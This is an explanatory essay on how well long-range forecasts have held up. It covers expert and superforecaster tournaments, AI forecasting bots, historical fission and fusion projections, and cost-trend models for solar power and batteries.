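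One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion. The other was about which countries' borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 specialists in proliferation and 9 in border disputes. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone gave probabilities in steps of 10% for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

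Tetlock and colleagues compared the results with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other is hard to beat because it assigns every country the actual base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier score | Base rate | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
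| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation. Even at 25 years, the specialists' score was about half that of the base rate, where lower is better. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by the same researchers to three commentators, lists the average 25-year forecasts. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea chances of 71 to 75%, while non-specialists gave them 51 to 54%. All three tested nuclear weapons. Specialists also gave Taiwan, Egypt, Japan and South Korea lower chances than non-specialists did, at 5% or less each. Their clearest mistake was giving Iran a 52% chance.

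Specialists predicted border changes no better than other forecasters, and accuracy fell faster than it did for proliferation. The Brier score worsened by about 0.005 a year, against 0.002 for proliferation. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, so the base rate's score worsens too. It is fairer to measure how much forecasters improved on the base rate. For borders, they removed about a third of its error at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25. The reply also measures discrimination directly, as the chance that a country where the event happened had received a higher probability than one where it didn't, with guessing scoring 0.5. The proliferation specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the score for forecasters on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

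To explain the difference, one commentator, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when events have causes regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, points out that proliferation is a technical subject, so a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important details. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions may capture most of what the specialists knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies can reassure it or outsiders can pressure it into stopping. Border disputes have many more causes, and hardly anyone is an expert on both Sudan and Quebec.

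This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead with useful probabilities, but it is limited. The specialists' advantage in spotting new nuclear powers depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of doing well, and they accept that a sceptic could attribute the result to easy questions in a quiet period of history. They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to longer horizons. Just after fifty years, the projected border forecasts become no better than always saying 50%, while those of proliferation specialists are still better than that at a hundred years. However, the curve was fitted to only three horizons, and always saying 50% is a very weak benchmark for events that seldom happen.

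A question about nuclear war is closer to a forecast of transformative technology, because the event has almost no base rate. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. A single outcome can't show which group had the better probability. The groups' estimates for the next hundred years hardly differed, at 40% and 42%.

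The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too slowly as the horizon grew. A steady risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years and 57% over forty. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years gave it a lower chance over 25 years than a steady risk would imply. Tetlock and colleagues note that risks need not be steady, but the pattern suggests that people anchor on their first number.

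### Superforecasters against specialists

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly over short horizons. The 172 questions covered dates from the next few years to 2100. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another, so the organisers could see whether argument would bring the groups' forecasts closer together.

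*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion didn't change either group's views much. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *XPT*, specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The groups disagreed less about nuclear risks. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, superforecasters expected more countries to acquire nuclear weapons than specialists did, but saw a lower risk of nuclear conflict. In Tetlock's 1997 sample, the specialists were the less worried group.

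By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results. AI had improved much faster than either group expected:

| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
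| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Scoring these probabilities as forecasts of four yes-or-no events gives a Brier score of about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters, both far worse than assigning 50% to every event. The four events are closely related, so the errors amount to one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

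Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists on the climate technology questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI because it advanced quickly, so their accuracy there doesn't necessarily show that they understand their own technology better.

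Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat assuming no change, and none that it beat extending the trend. The questions somewhat favored the simple methods, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

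The organisers found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. They had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the results give little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems make short-range forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which bots built on large language models answer some of the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. The organisers combine the forecasts of the ten best bots and compare the result with the professionals' combined forecast. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

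| Tournament | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, so the best individual forecasters are still human.

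Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that in late August a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

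A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts dated from 2024, however, so the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI forecasts. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this problem because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

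These contests last weeks or months, so they do not show that any forecaster, human or AI, can predict forty years ahead. One typical question, according to Metaculus, is how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster can answer that well by reading recent news and assuming that little will change, and an AI can read a great deal of news. Neither approach helps much in predicting whether someone will invent a new source of energy by 2066.

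Researchers can't easily avoid the wait for long-range forecasts to resolve by testing AI on old questions. A model asked to forecast the year 2000 from the evidence of 1960 was probably trained on text about the year 2000. Even for recent questions, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, casts doubt on claims that AI matches superforecasters if the AI was tested on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the outcome often leaks into such tests.

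## Nuclear energy: forecasts for fission and fusion

Fission reactors split heavy atoms such as uranium and have supplied electricity since the 1950s. Fusion joins light atoms, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and no power station runs on it yet. In the twenty years after 1954, many officials and experts expected fission to dominate electricity supply by 2000 and fusion to follow. Fission became a large industry, but only about a tenth of the size forecast in the mid-1970s. Fusion has so far missed every official target date for a demonstration power plant.

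### "Too cheap to meter"

The most famous nuclear forecast comes from a 1954 speech to science writers by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He expected that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter".

Defenders of the industry have since argued that Strauss meant fusion, on which the AEC had a secret research programme. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech dealt with fission. When radio interviewers asked about commercial reactors a few days later, Strauss repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it come true. He was far more cautious about fusion, which he called a "very" long-range prospect in 1955.

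Strauss told the science writers that he was speaking for himself and not for the AEC, and the electricity industry disowned the remark. The president of one utility called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Later estimates support that objection. Euratom (1967), the European Community's atomic energy agency, expected electricity from a new reactor to cost 0.45 US cents per kilowatt-hour, including 0.17 cents for fuel, so free fuel would still have left 62% of the cost.

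### What forecasters expected and what utilities built

The official forecasts gave capacities in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor. An early AEC forecast was for 2 GW in the United States by 1960, but Time magazine later reported that the country would be lucky to have 0.75. Orders then boomed, and forecasts rose with them. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, listed successive forecasts of US capacity in 1980:

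| Forecast made in | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GW expected in 1980 | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The United States had about 52 GW of nuclear capacity in 1980. The 1962 forecast, made 18 years ahead, was the closest. The last forecast, made only six years ahead, was almost twice the actual figure.

Forecasters were extrapolating from orders rather than from experience. In a 1967 review, Resources, an American magazine on energy and the environment, noted that the top of each Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast range tended to become the bottom of the next. In October 1967, the United States had 16 working plants totaling 2.8 GW, with another 55 GW under construction or planned.

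Forecasts for 2000 missed by more:

| Forecast | Made in | GW expected in 2000 | GW in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community (six members) | 1967 | 370 | 91 |
| United States | 1972 | 825–1,500 | 97.5 |
| World | 1975 | 3,600 (maximum 5,300) | 351 |
| France | Late 1970s | 158 | 63 |
| United States | 1979 | 340 | 97.5 |
| World | About 1979 | 1,030–1,650 | 351 |

Muehlhauser quotes the European forecast as one precise enough to judge. It predicted that capacity would grow a hundredfold, from 3.7 GW in 1970 to 370 GW in 2000, or 16.6% a year. The capacities of the six countries in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Energy Data* (2001) add up to 91 GW, which means growth of about 11% a year from the same starting point. Over thirty years, the difference of five or six percentage points a year produced a fourfold error.

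*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports the AEC's 1972 range for America. The first world forecast is from Goodman and Krymm, and the later one is from Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development*. The world total for 2000 comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of the ranges contained the outcome. Goodman and Krymm warned that nuclear forecasts depended on the forecaster's optimism and the date of the forecast, but the actual figure was a tenth of the one they considered most likely.

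### Why the extrapolation failed

Weaker demand for electricity would have been enough to make the American forecasts wrong. In 2000, all US power stations combined had a capacity of 807 GW, less than the low end of the AEC's forecast for nuclear power alone. Before the oil crisis of 1973, planners assumed that electricity use would keep growing by 7 to 8% a year until the end of the century. At 7%, it would have grown more than fivefold in 25 years. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, almost all energy models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated US demand in 2000. The only forecast that came close was meant to illustrate a future powered by renewables.

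The oil crisis was expected to help nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that a reactor's fuel savings would repay its extra construction cost within three or four years. But expensive oil also slowed demand growth, and high interest rates hurt reactors more than other power stations because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity.

Demand can't explain the whole shortfall, however. In 1966 and 1967, American utilities chose nuclear power for at least half of their planned steam-electric capacity. If reactors had provided half of all capacity in 2000, the country would have had about 400 GW of nuclear power. They provided only 12%, mainly because they cost much more to build than expected.

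Signs of this were visible in the year of the European forecast. *Resources* reported that General Electric was losing money on plants it had sold at fixed prices, and that the cost of nuclear electricity at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had risen 15% in a year, to about the same as coal. Utilities were ordering reactors that averaged about 900 megawatts, while those already working averaged 175. American reactors begun between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s eventually cost, on average, about three times their original estimates.

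Regulation can explain only part of the rise in costs, although the industry's supporters often blame it. Prices were rising before most of the new rules existed. Regulators did demand expensive changes, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but Gielecki and Hewlett also describe bad management at several plants and more corrosion than engineers had expected. Regulation's share of the increase is still disputed, because some of the rules responded to real faults in designs that manufacturers had scaled up too quickly.

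American nuclear expansion was already faltering before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so accidents explain only part of the shortfall. Utilities completed no American reactor ordered after 1973, and they placed their last order of the century in 1978. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1979 that government expectations had already fallen to 340 GW before the accident. It also estimated that capacity would peak at 152 GW if regulators issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that had one. The actual figure was a third lower because utilities abandoned many plants that had permits.

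In some countries, accidents did decide the future of nuclear power. Euratom expected Italy to have 12 GW of nuclear capacity by 1980. Italy never came near that, and it closed its last reactors after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and a referendum in 1987.

France is a useful test because its government stayed committed to nuclear power and built standard designs in long series. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of the country's nuclear policy, official planners in 1973 expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430. Reducing the forecast of 158 GW of nuclear capacity in the same proportion gives 91 GW, so weaker demand explains roughly two thirds of the French shortfall. This estimate is rough because the two forecasts come from different years. In the United States, the loss of market share mattered much more.

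Official forecasts are rising again. World Nuclear News's *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* gives a high case of 992 GW worldwide by 2050, up from 377 GW at the end of 2024. Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* adds a low case of 561 GW and notes that this was the fifth upward revision in a row. Reaching the low case would take a net gain of about 7 GW a year, and the high case about 24 GW. World capacity grew by only 26 GW between 2000 and 2024, or about 1 GW a year. Repeated upward revisions were also typical in the 1960s and turned out to be a poor guide.

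### Seventy years of fusion dates

The physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in August 1955. He predicted that within two decades somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner. Later forecasts were more specific:

| Made in | Forecaster | What was to happen | By | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
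| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy | 1975 | 20 |
| 1964 | RAND panel (median) | Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 22 |
| 1976 | US government plan (reference case) | Demonstration power plant | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration of fusion power | 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | Advisers to the US Department of Energy | Demonstration power plant | 2025 | 35 |

Whether Bhabha's forecast was right depends partly on how one interprets its wording. Experimenters were producing small amounts of fusion in the laboratory by the late 1950s, so a lenient judge could say he was right. If he meant a useful source of energy, his forecast was too early by at least fifty years.

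For 25 years the expected date for fusion power stayed about twenty years away, and then it moved further off. Some officials were more cautious, and GAO (1979) warned Congress not to rely on fusion to solve the country's energy problems in the near or medium term. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), twenty years was the most optimistic schedule Congress ever considered, and estimates of 40 to 50 years were circulating in the early 1980s.

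### Did the money never come?

Fusion researchers often reply that the forecasts assumed funding that governments never provided. Their best evidence is the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gave five dates, one for each level of effort:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary steady budget | Possibly never |
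| Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s (reference case 1998) |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

The planners put the total cost from 1978 onward at about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. Over the twenty years to 1998, that averages about $750 million a year, or more than $1.5 billion in 2000 dollars. In Rowberg's history of the budget, also in 2000 dollars, funding never exceeded $1 billion a year. It fell sharply after 1985, and Congress cut it by 40% for 1996. By 2000 the programme was about as small as it had been in the early 1970s.

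So the United States never tested the forecast of 1998, because it did not pay for the programme on which that date depended. But this doesn't show that the money would have produced a power plant on time. The $15 billion was itself a forecast, and fusion projects that did get their money have also run late or fallen short:

- The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, the plan's next large machine, opened at Princeton in 1982. Its designers aimed for as much fusion power as the heating power they put in. It reached a little over a quarter of that.
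- The National Ignition Facility in California, a laser laboratory that cost about $3.5 billion, opened in 2009 with the aim of achieving ignition by 2012. It succeeded in 2022.
- ITER, an international reactor in southern France, was due to begin operating in 2016 when its members signed their agreement in 2006. They now expect research to start in 2034. Its estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and manufacturing defects and assembly problems caused much of the recent delay.

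Fusion funding also depended on the energy markets that had made the fission forecasts wrong. Department of Energy planners abandoned the goal of a working reactor system by 2000 partly because new energy supplies had become less urgent (Department of Energy, 1985). A forecast whose date depends on funding should therefore include a probability of getting that funding. If a plant had a 60% chance of running by 1998 with full funding, almost no chance without it, and a 20% chance of being fully funded, the forecast should have been about 12%.

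### From a burning plasma to a power plant

Deuterium and tritium have to be heated to more than 100 million degrees to fuse. At that temperature they form a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Energy gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Four fifths of the fusion energy escapes in neutrons, and the remaining fifth can heat the plasma. At a Q of 5, this self-heating equals the outside heating, and physicists call the plasma "burning".

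The main approach to fusion uses magnets to hold the plasma in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. The best tokamak result is still a Q (the ratio of fusion power to heating power) of 0.67, from the Joint European Torus in England in 1997. ITER's target is a Q of 10, or 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

A power plant has to produce a gain for the whole site as well as for the plasma. Suppose a plant matches ITER's target, its heating equipment delivers 40% of the electricity it draws, and its turbines turn 40% of the heat into electricity:

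- Heating the plasma takes 50 / 0.4 = 125 megawatts of electricity.
- The turbines produce (500 + 50) × 0.4 = 220 megawatts.
- The difference is 95 megawatts, which also has to run the pumps and the refrigeration for the magnets.

With a tenfold plasma gain (a Q of 10), the plant would therefore have little or no electricity to sell. At a Q of 30, it would have 495 megawatts left before powering its pumps and refrigeration. ITER will not generate electricity.

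The laser result of December 2022 shows the same gap more clearly. The National Ignition Facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target containing a tiny fuel capsule, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than reached the target. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Converted to electricity at 40% efficiency, the energy released would have yielded about 1.3 megajoules, less than 0.5% of what the lasers drew. In April 2025 the facility reached 8.6 megajoules, a gain of about 4, which is still far less than the electricity the lasers use.

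Better lasers would help a great deal, because the facility's are old and inefficient. If new lasers were 10% efficient and each target had a gain of 100, a 2-megajoule shot would use 20 megajoules of electricity and produce 80, for a net 60. A one-gigawatt plant would need about 17 shots a second, or more than 1.4 million targets a day, whereas the present facility fires about once a day at most. Each shot would yield about 17 kilowatt-hours, worth $1.70 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so a precisely made target would have to cost well under a dollar.

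Fuel supply is another problem for both approaches. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years and is very rare in nature. A one-gigawatt plant would burn roughly 140 kilograms a year, several times the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron, and some neutrons are always lost, so the lithium blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons. Nobody has run a complete blanket of this kind on a fusion machine.

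The neutrons also damage the reactor's structure and make it radioactive. No existing facility can test materials against neutrons as numerous and energetic as those a power plant would produce, although Spain is building one. If operators have to replace the inner wall by remote control every few years, the plant will be shut down much of the time.

Because these requirements are separate, a breakthrough in one of them moves the final date only a little. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave laser ignition a 90% chance of ever succeeding. The forecaster also gave a 50% chance to each of three later steps by 2066, assuming the steps before it had succeeded: sufficient plant-wide gain, a working fuel supply with durable materials, and a competitive price. The chance of commercial laser fusion by 2066 was then 0.9 × 0.5³, or 11%. Ignition in 2022 raised it to 12.5%. A larger increase would be reasonable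 only for someone who had seriously doubted ignition or who thought it made the later steps easier.

### Fusion in late 2026

Under its current schedule, announced in 2024, ITER is due to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and start deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039. A demonstration plant that depends on those results could hardly run before the 2050s. Some governments don't intend to wait. Britain, for example, plans a prototype plant for about 2040.

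Private companies have announced much earlier dates:

| Company | Announced in | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Prototype within five years, a product within ten | Missed |
| General Fusion | 2021 | Demonstration plant in England operating in 2025 | Not built |
| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Missed; Polaris only started up that December |
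| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2021 | More energy out of its SPARC plasma than in by 2025 | Missed; later put back to 2027 |
| Helion | 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Not yet due |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2024 | 400-megawatt plant in Virginia in the early 2030s | Not yet due |

All four targets that have come due were missed. They are well-known announcements rather than a random sample, and some misses are more serious than others. Lockheed Martin never produced its reactor, whereas Commonwealth Fusion Systems is two years behind a four-year schedule with SPARC, which is far smaller than ITER and uses stronger magnets. That is still a long delay, and SPARC is an experiment that will not generate electricity.

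Fusion specialists remain optimistic. In a poll at an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in London in 2023, about 65% of respondents expected fusion to supply a grid at a viable cost by 2035, and about 90% by 2040. Most companies that answer the Fusion Industry Association's annual surveys also expect fusion electricity on a grid before 2040. People who work on fusion have good information about it, but they have also committed their careers or their investors' money to it, and their predecessors' forecasts were wrong for decades.

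The cost of fusion power is even less certain than the date, since nobody has built a fusion power plant. Many recent estimates for early plants are above $100 per megawatt-hour, mostly because of construction costs, as was the case for fission. Even with free fuel, a plant that costs $10,000 per kilowatt, pays 8% of that each year to its lenders and owners, and runs 80% of the time would need to earn about $114 per megawatt-hour to cover construction alone. At $5,000 per kilowatt, it would need $57.

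Even if the companies succeed, fusion would have to spread unusually fast to be in wide use by the 2060s. If the first machine to produce net electricity runs in 2030 and fusion then takes as long to spread as the four electricity technologies that Gross and colleagues studied, it will come into wide use between 2069 and 2085.

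## Solar power and batteries: cost trends against expert judgement

The 1970s also produced an ambitious forecast for solar power, and enough time has passed to check it at forty years. In October 1973, the month the Arab oil embargo began, the US National Science Foundation held a conference in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, on whether solar cells, which already powered satellites, could supply ordinary electricity. Specialists there recommended a ten-year programme to cut the price to $0.50 per watt by 1985, with factories able to make 500 megawatts of cells a year. (Manufacturers rate cells by their output in full sunlight.) The government gave the job to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Callaghan and McDonald (1986), in *Electricity from Photovoltaic Solar Cells*, the project's final report, describe the results:

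| | Goal for 1985 | Result by 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per watt, in 1985 dollars | $1.07 | About $5 |
| US production per year | 500 megawatts | 8 megawatts |
| Share of sunlight converted | 10% | 8–11% in modules bought in 1984, over 15% in a new design |
| Working life | 20 years | Estimated at more than 10 years |

Some people treated the goal as a forecast. A man who testified to Congress in 1976 later wrote on the website of Standard Solar, an American solar company, that he had expected solar power to be competitive by 1986 and was wrong by about thirty years.

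Over forty years, the forecast looks much better. The price goal is equivalent to about $2 in 2013 dollars, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a solar module in 2013 at $0.82 per watt. A forecaster who had said in 1973 that solar cells would cost 50 cents per watt within forty years would have been right with plenty to spare. *The Jet Propulsion Laboratory low-cost solar array project, 1974-1986* lists further goals, which the industry also met long after their dates:

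| Goal (prices in 1975 dollars) | Due | Met |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 per watt | 1986 | Around 2010 |
| $0.10 to $0.30 per watt | 1990 | Upper end by 2013, lower end in the late 2010s |
| About 50 gigawatts installed in the United States | 2000 | Around 2017 |

As with fusion, funding fell short. The project received about half of the $295 million (in 1974 dollars) that the Cherry Hill specialists had asked for. Callaghan and McDonald nevertheless argued that the research had essentially succeeded, because a factory using the best methods of 1985 could have sold modules at $1.45 per watt. But nobody had built such a factory, and it would have had to make 25 megawatts of modules a year, when the whole world made about 16.

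Pessimists were also wrong about this price. In the early 1980s, according to TaiyangNews' *Price Trends Since The Early Solar Years*, some experts calculated that the price of silicon cells could not fall much below $1 per watt. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost exactly the Cherry Hill goal, which optimists expected manufacturers to reach by 1985. Prices fell below that level around 2010 and kept falling.

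### Two ways to extend a cost trend

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to how much of it manufacturers have ever made. The relationship, also called Wright's law, is

unit cost = a × Q^(−b),

where Q is cumulative production, a is a constant and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

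Solar modules from 1985 to 2013 make a good example:

- The price fell from about $9 to $0.82 per watt in 2013 dollars, a factor of 11.
- Cumulative production rose from roughly 0.1 to 140 gigawatts, a factor of 1,400, or about ten and a half doublings.
- b is therefore ln 11 / ln 1,400 = 0.33.
- The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.33), or about 20%.

The simpler alternative is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. When researchers tested six formulas for predicting cost on the past costs of 62 technologies, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

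The two formulas did almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. When it does, it doubles at regular intervals, and both formulas give a steady yearly decline in cost. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that solar energy production grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. With b at 0.33, that implies a cost decline of about 11% a year, close to the 10% that Farmer and Lafond measured from 1980 onward.

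This also means that using both formulas doesn't give a forecaster two independent predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate than the other formula, and that when one makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Most users of these curves publish a single forecast line. Farmer and Lafond estimated how far actual costs are likely to be from that line. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by the average trend plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. If a silicon shortage keeps prices flat for three years, the forecast continues from the higher price and doesn't return to the old line.

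A forecaster who estimates the trend from m years of data and extends it t years ahead will make an error in log cost with a variance of

K² × (t + t²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, t, reflects shocks that accumulate along the way. The second, t²/m, is there because the estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year.

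For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15. With 20 years of data and a horizon of 40 years:

- t + t²/m = 40 + 1,600/20 = 120
- the variance is 0.15² × 120 = 2.7
- the standard deviation is √2.7 = 1.64, and e^1.64 is about 5.

One standard deviation is therefore a factor of about five in either direction, and two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the true trend. Even this range is too narrow, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched past errors much better. With their best-fitting value for this effect, the factor at forty years is about nine.

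The table applies both versions to a technology whose cost has been falling by about 10% a year, taking today's cost as 100.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | One standard deviation, simple model | One standard deviation, shocks in runs | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.2 | 17 to 80 |
| 20 | 14 | Factor of 2.6 | Factor of 3.6 | 4 to 49 |
| 40 | 1.8 | Factor of 5.2 | Factor of 9.3 | 0.2 to 17 |

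(The range uses the wider of the two factors.)

A forecast that the cost will fall over forty years is much safer than a forecast of how far it will fall. The model gives only about a 4% chance that the technology will cost more than it does today, but its range for the fall runs from sixfold to five-hundredfold, and about a third of outcomes should lie outside that range.

The evidence for the model also comes from horizons much shorter than forty years. Farmer and Lafond tested it by using data up to past dates to forecast later costs, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. None of the forecasts they used extended more than 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, though at the longer horizons costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

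Extrapolating from a short price record can produce large errors, as solar power shows. Module prices fell from $75 per watt in 1975 to $5 in 1985, or about 24% a year. Anyone who extended that decline would have expected the industry to meet the Cherry Hill goal in 1991, about twenty years before it did. Production had started from almost nothing, so the first doublings came very quickly. A forecaster using an experience curve could have allowed for slower doublings later, but only by also predicting how fast production would grow.

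### Experts and agencies against the trend

From about 2010, most professional forecasts of clean energy costs were too high, the opposite error from the goals of the 1970s. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had produced them using the large energy and economic models that inform the UN's climate panel.

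| | Yearly fall | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | Under 6% | Under 46% |
| Actual | 15% | 80% |

Many of these models contain an experience curve, but the modellers added limits to it. Some set a floor on the cost of solar power, and actual costs have repeatedly fallen below such floors. The modellers added limits because their programs calculate the cheapest energy system from both present and future costs, and the unrestricted result might have solar plants being built faster than any country could build them. But Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the floors, and every such limit makes solar look more expensive.

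The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, made similar errors. Even its most optimistic scenarios put solar costs well above their actual level. Way and colleagues say that its projections also systematically underestimated how much solar power countries would install. For years, its central scenarios showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept rising.

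The agency and the modellers reply that these are projections of what would follow from certain policies, not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the installation figures, since governments kept adding subsidies that the scenarios had left out, but it is weaker for costs. Even the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies projected costs that were far too high.

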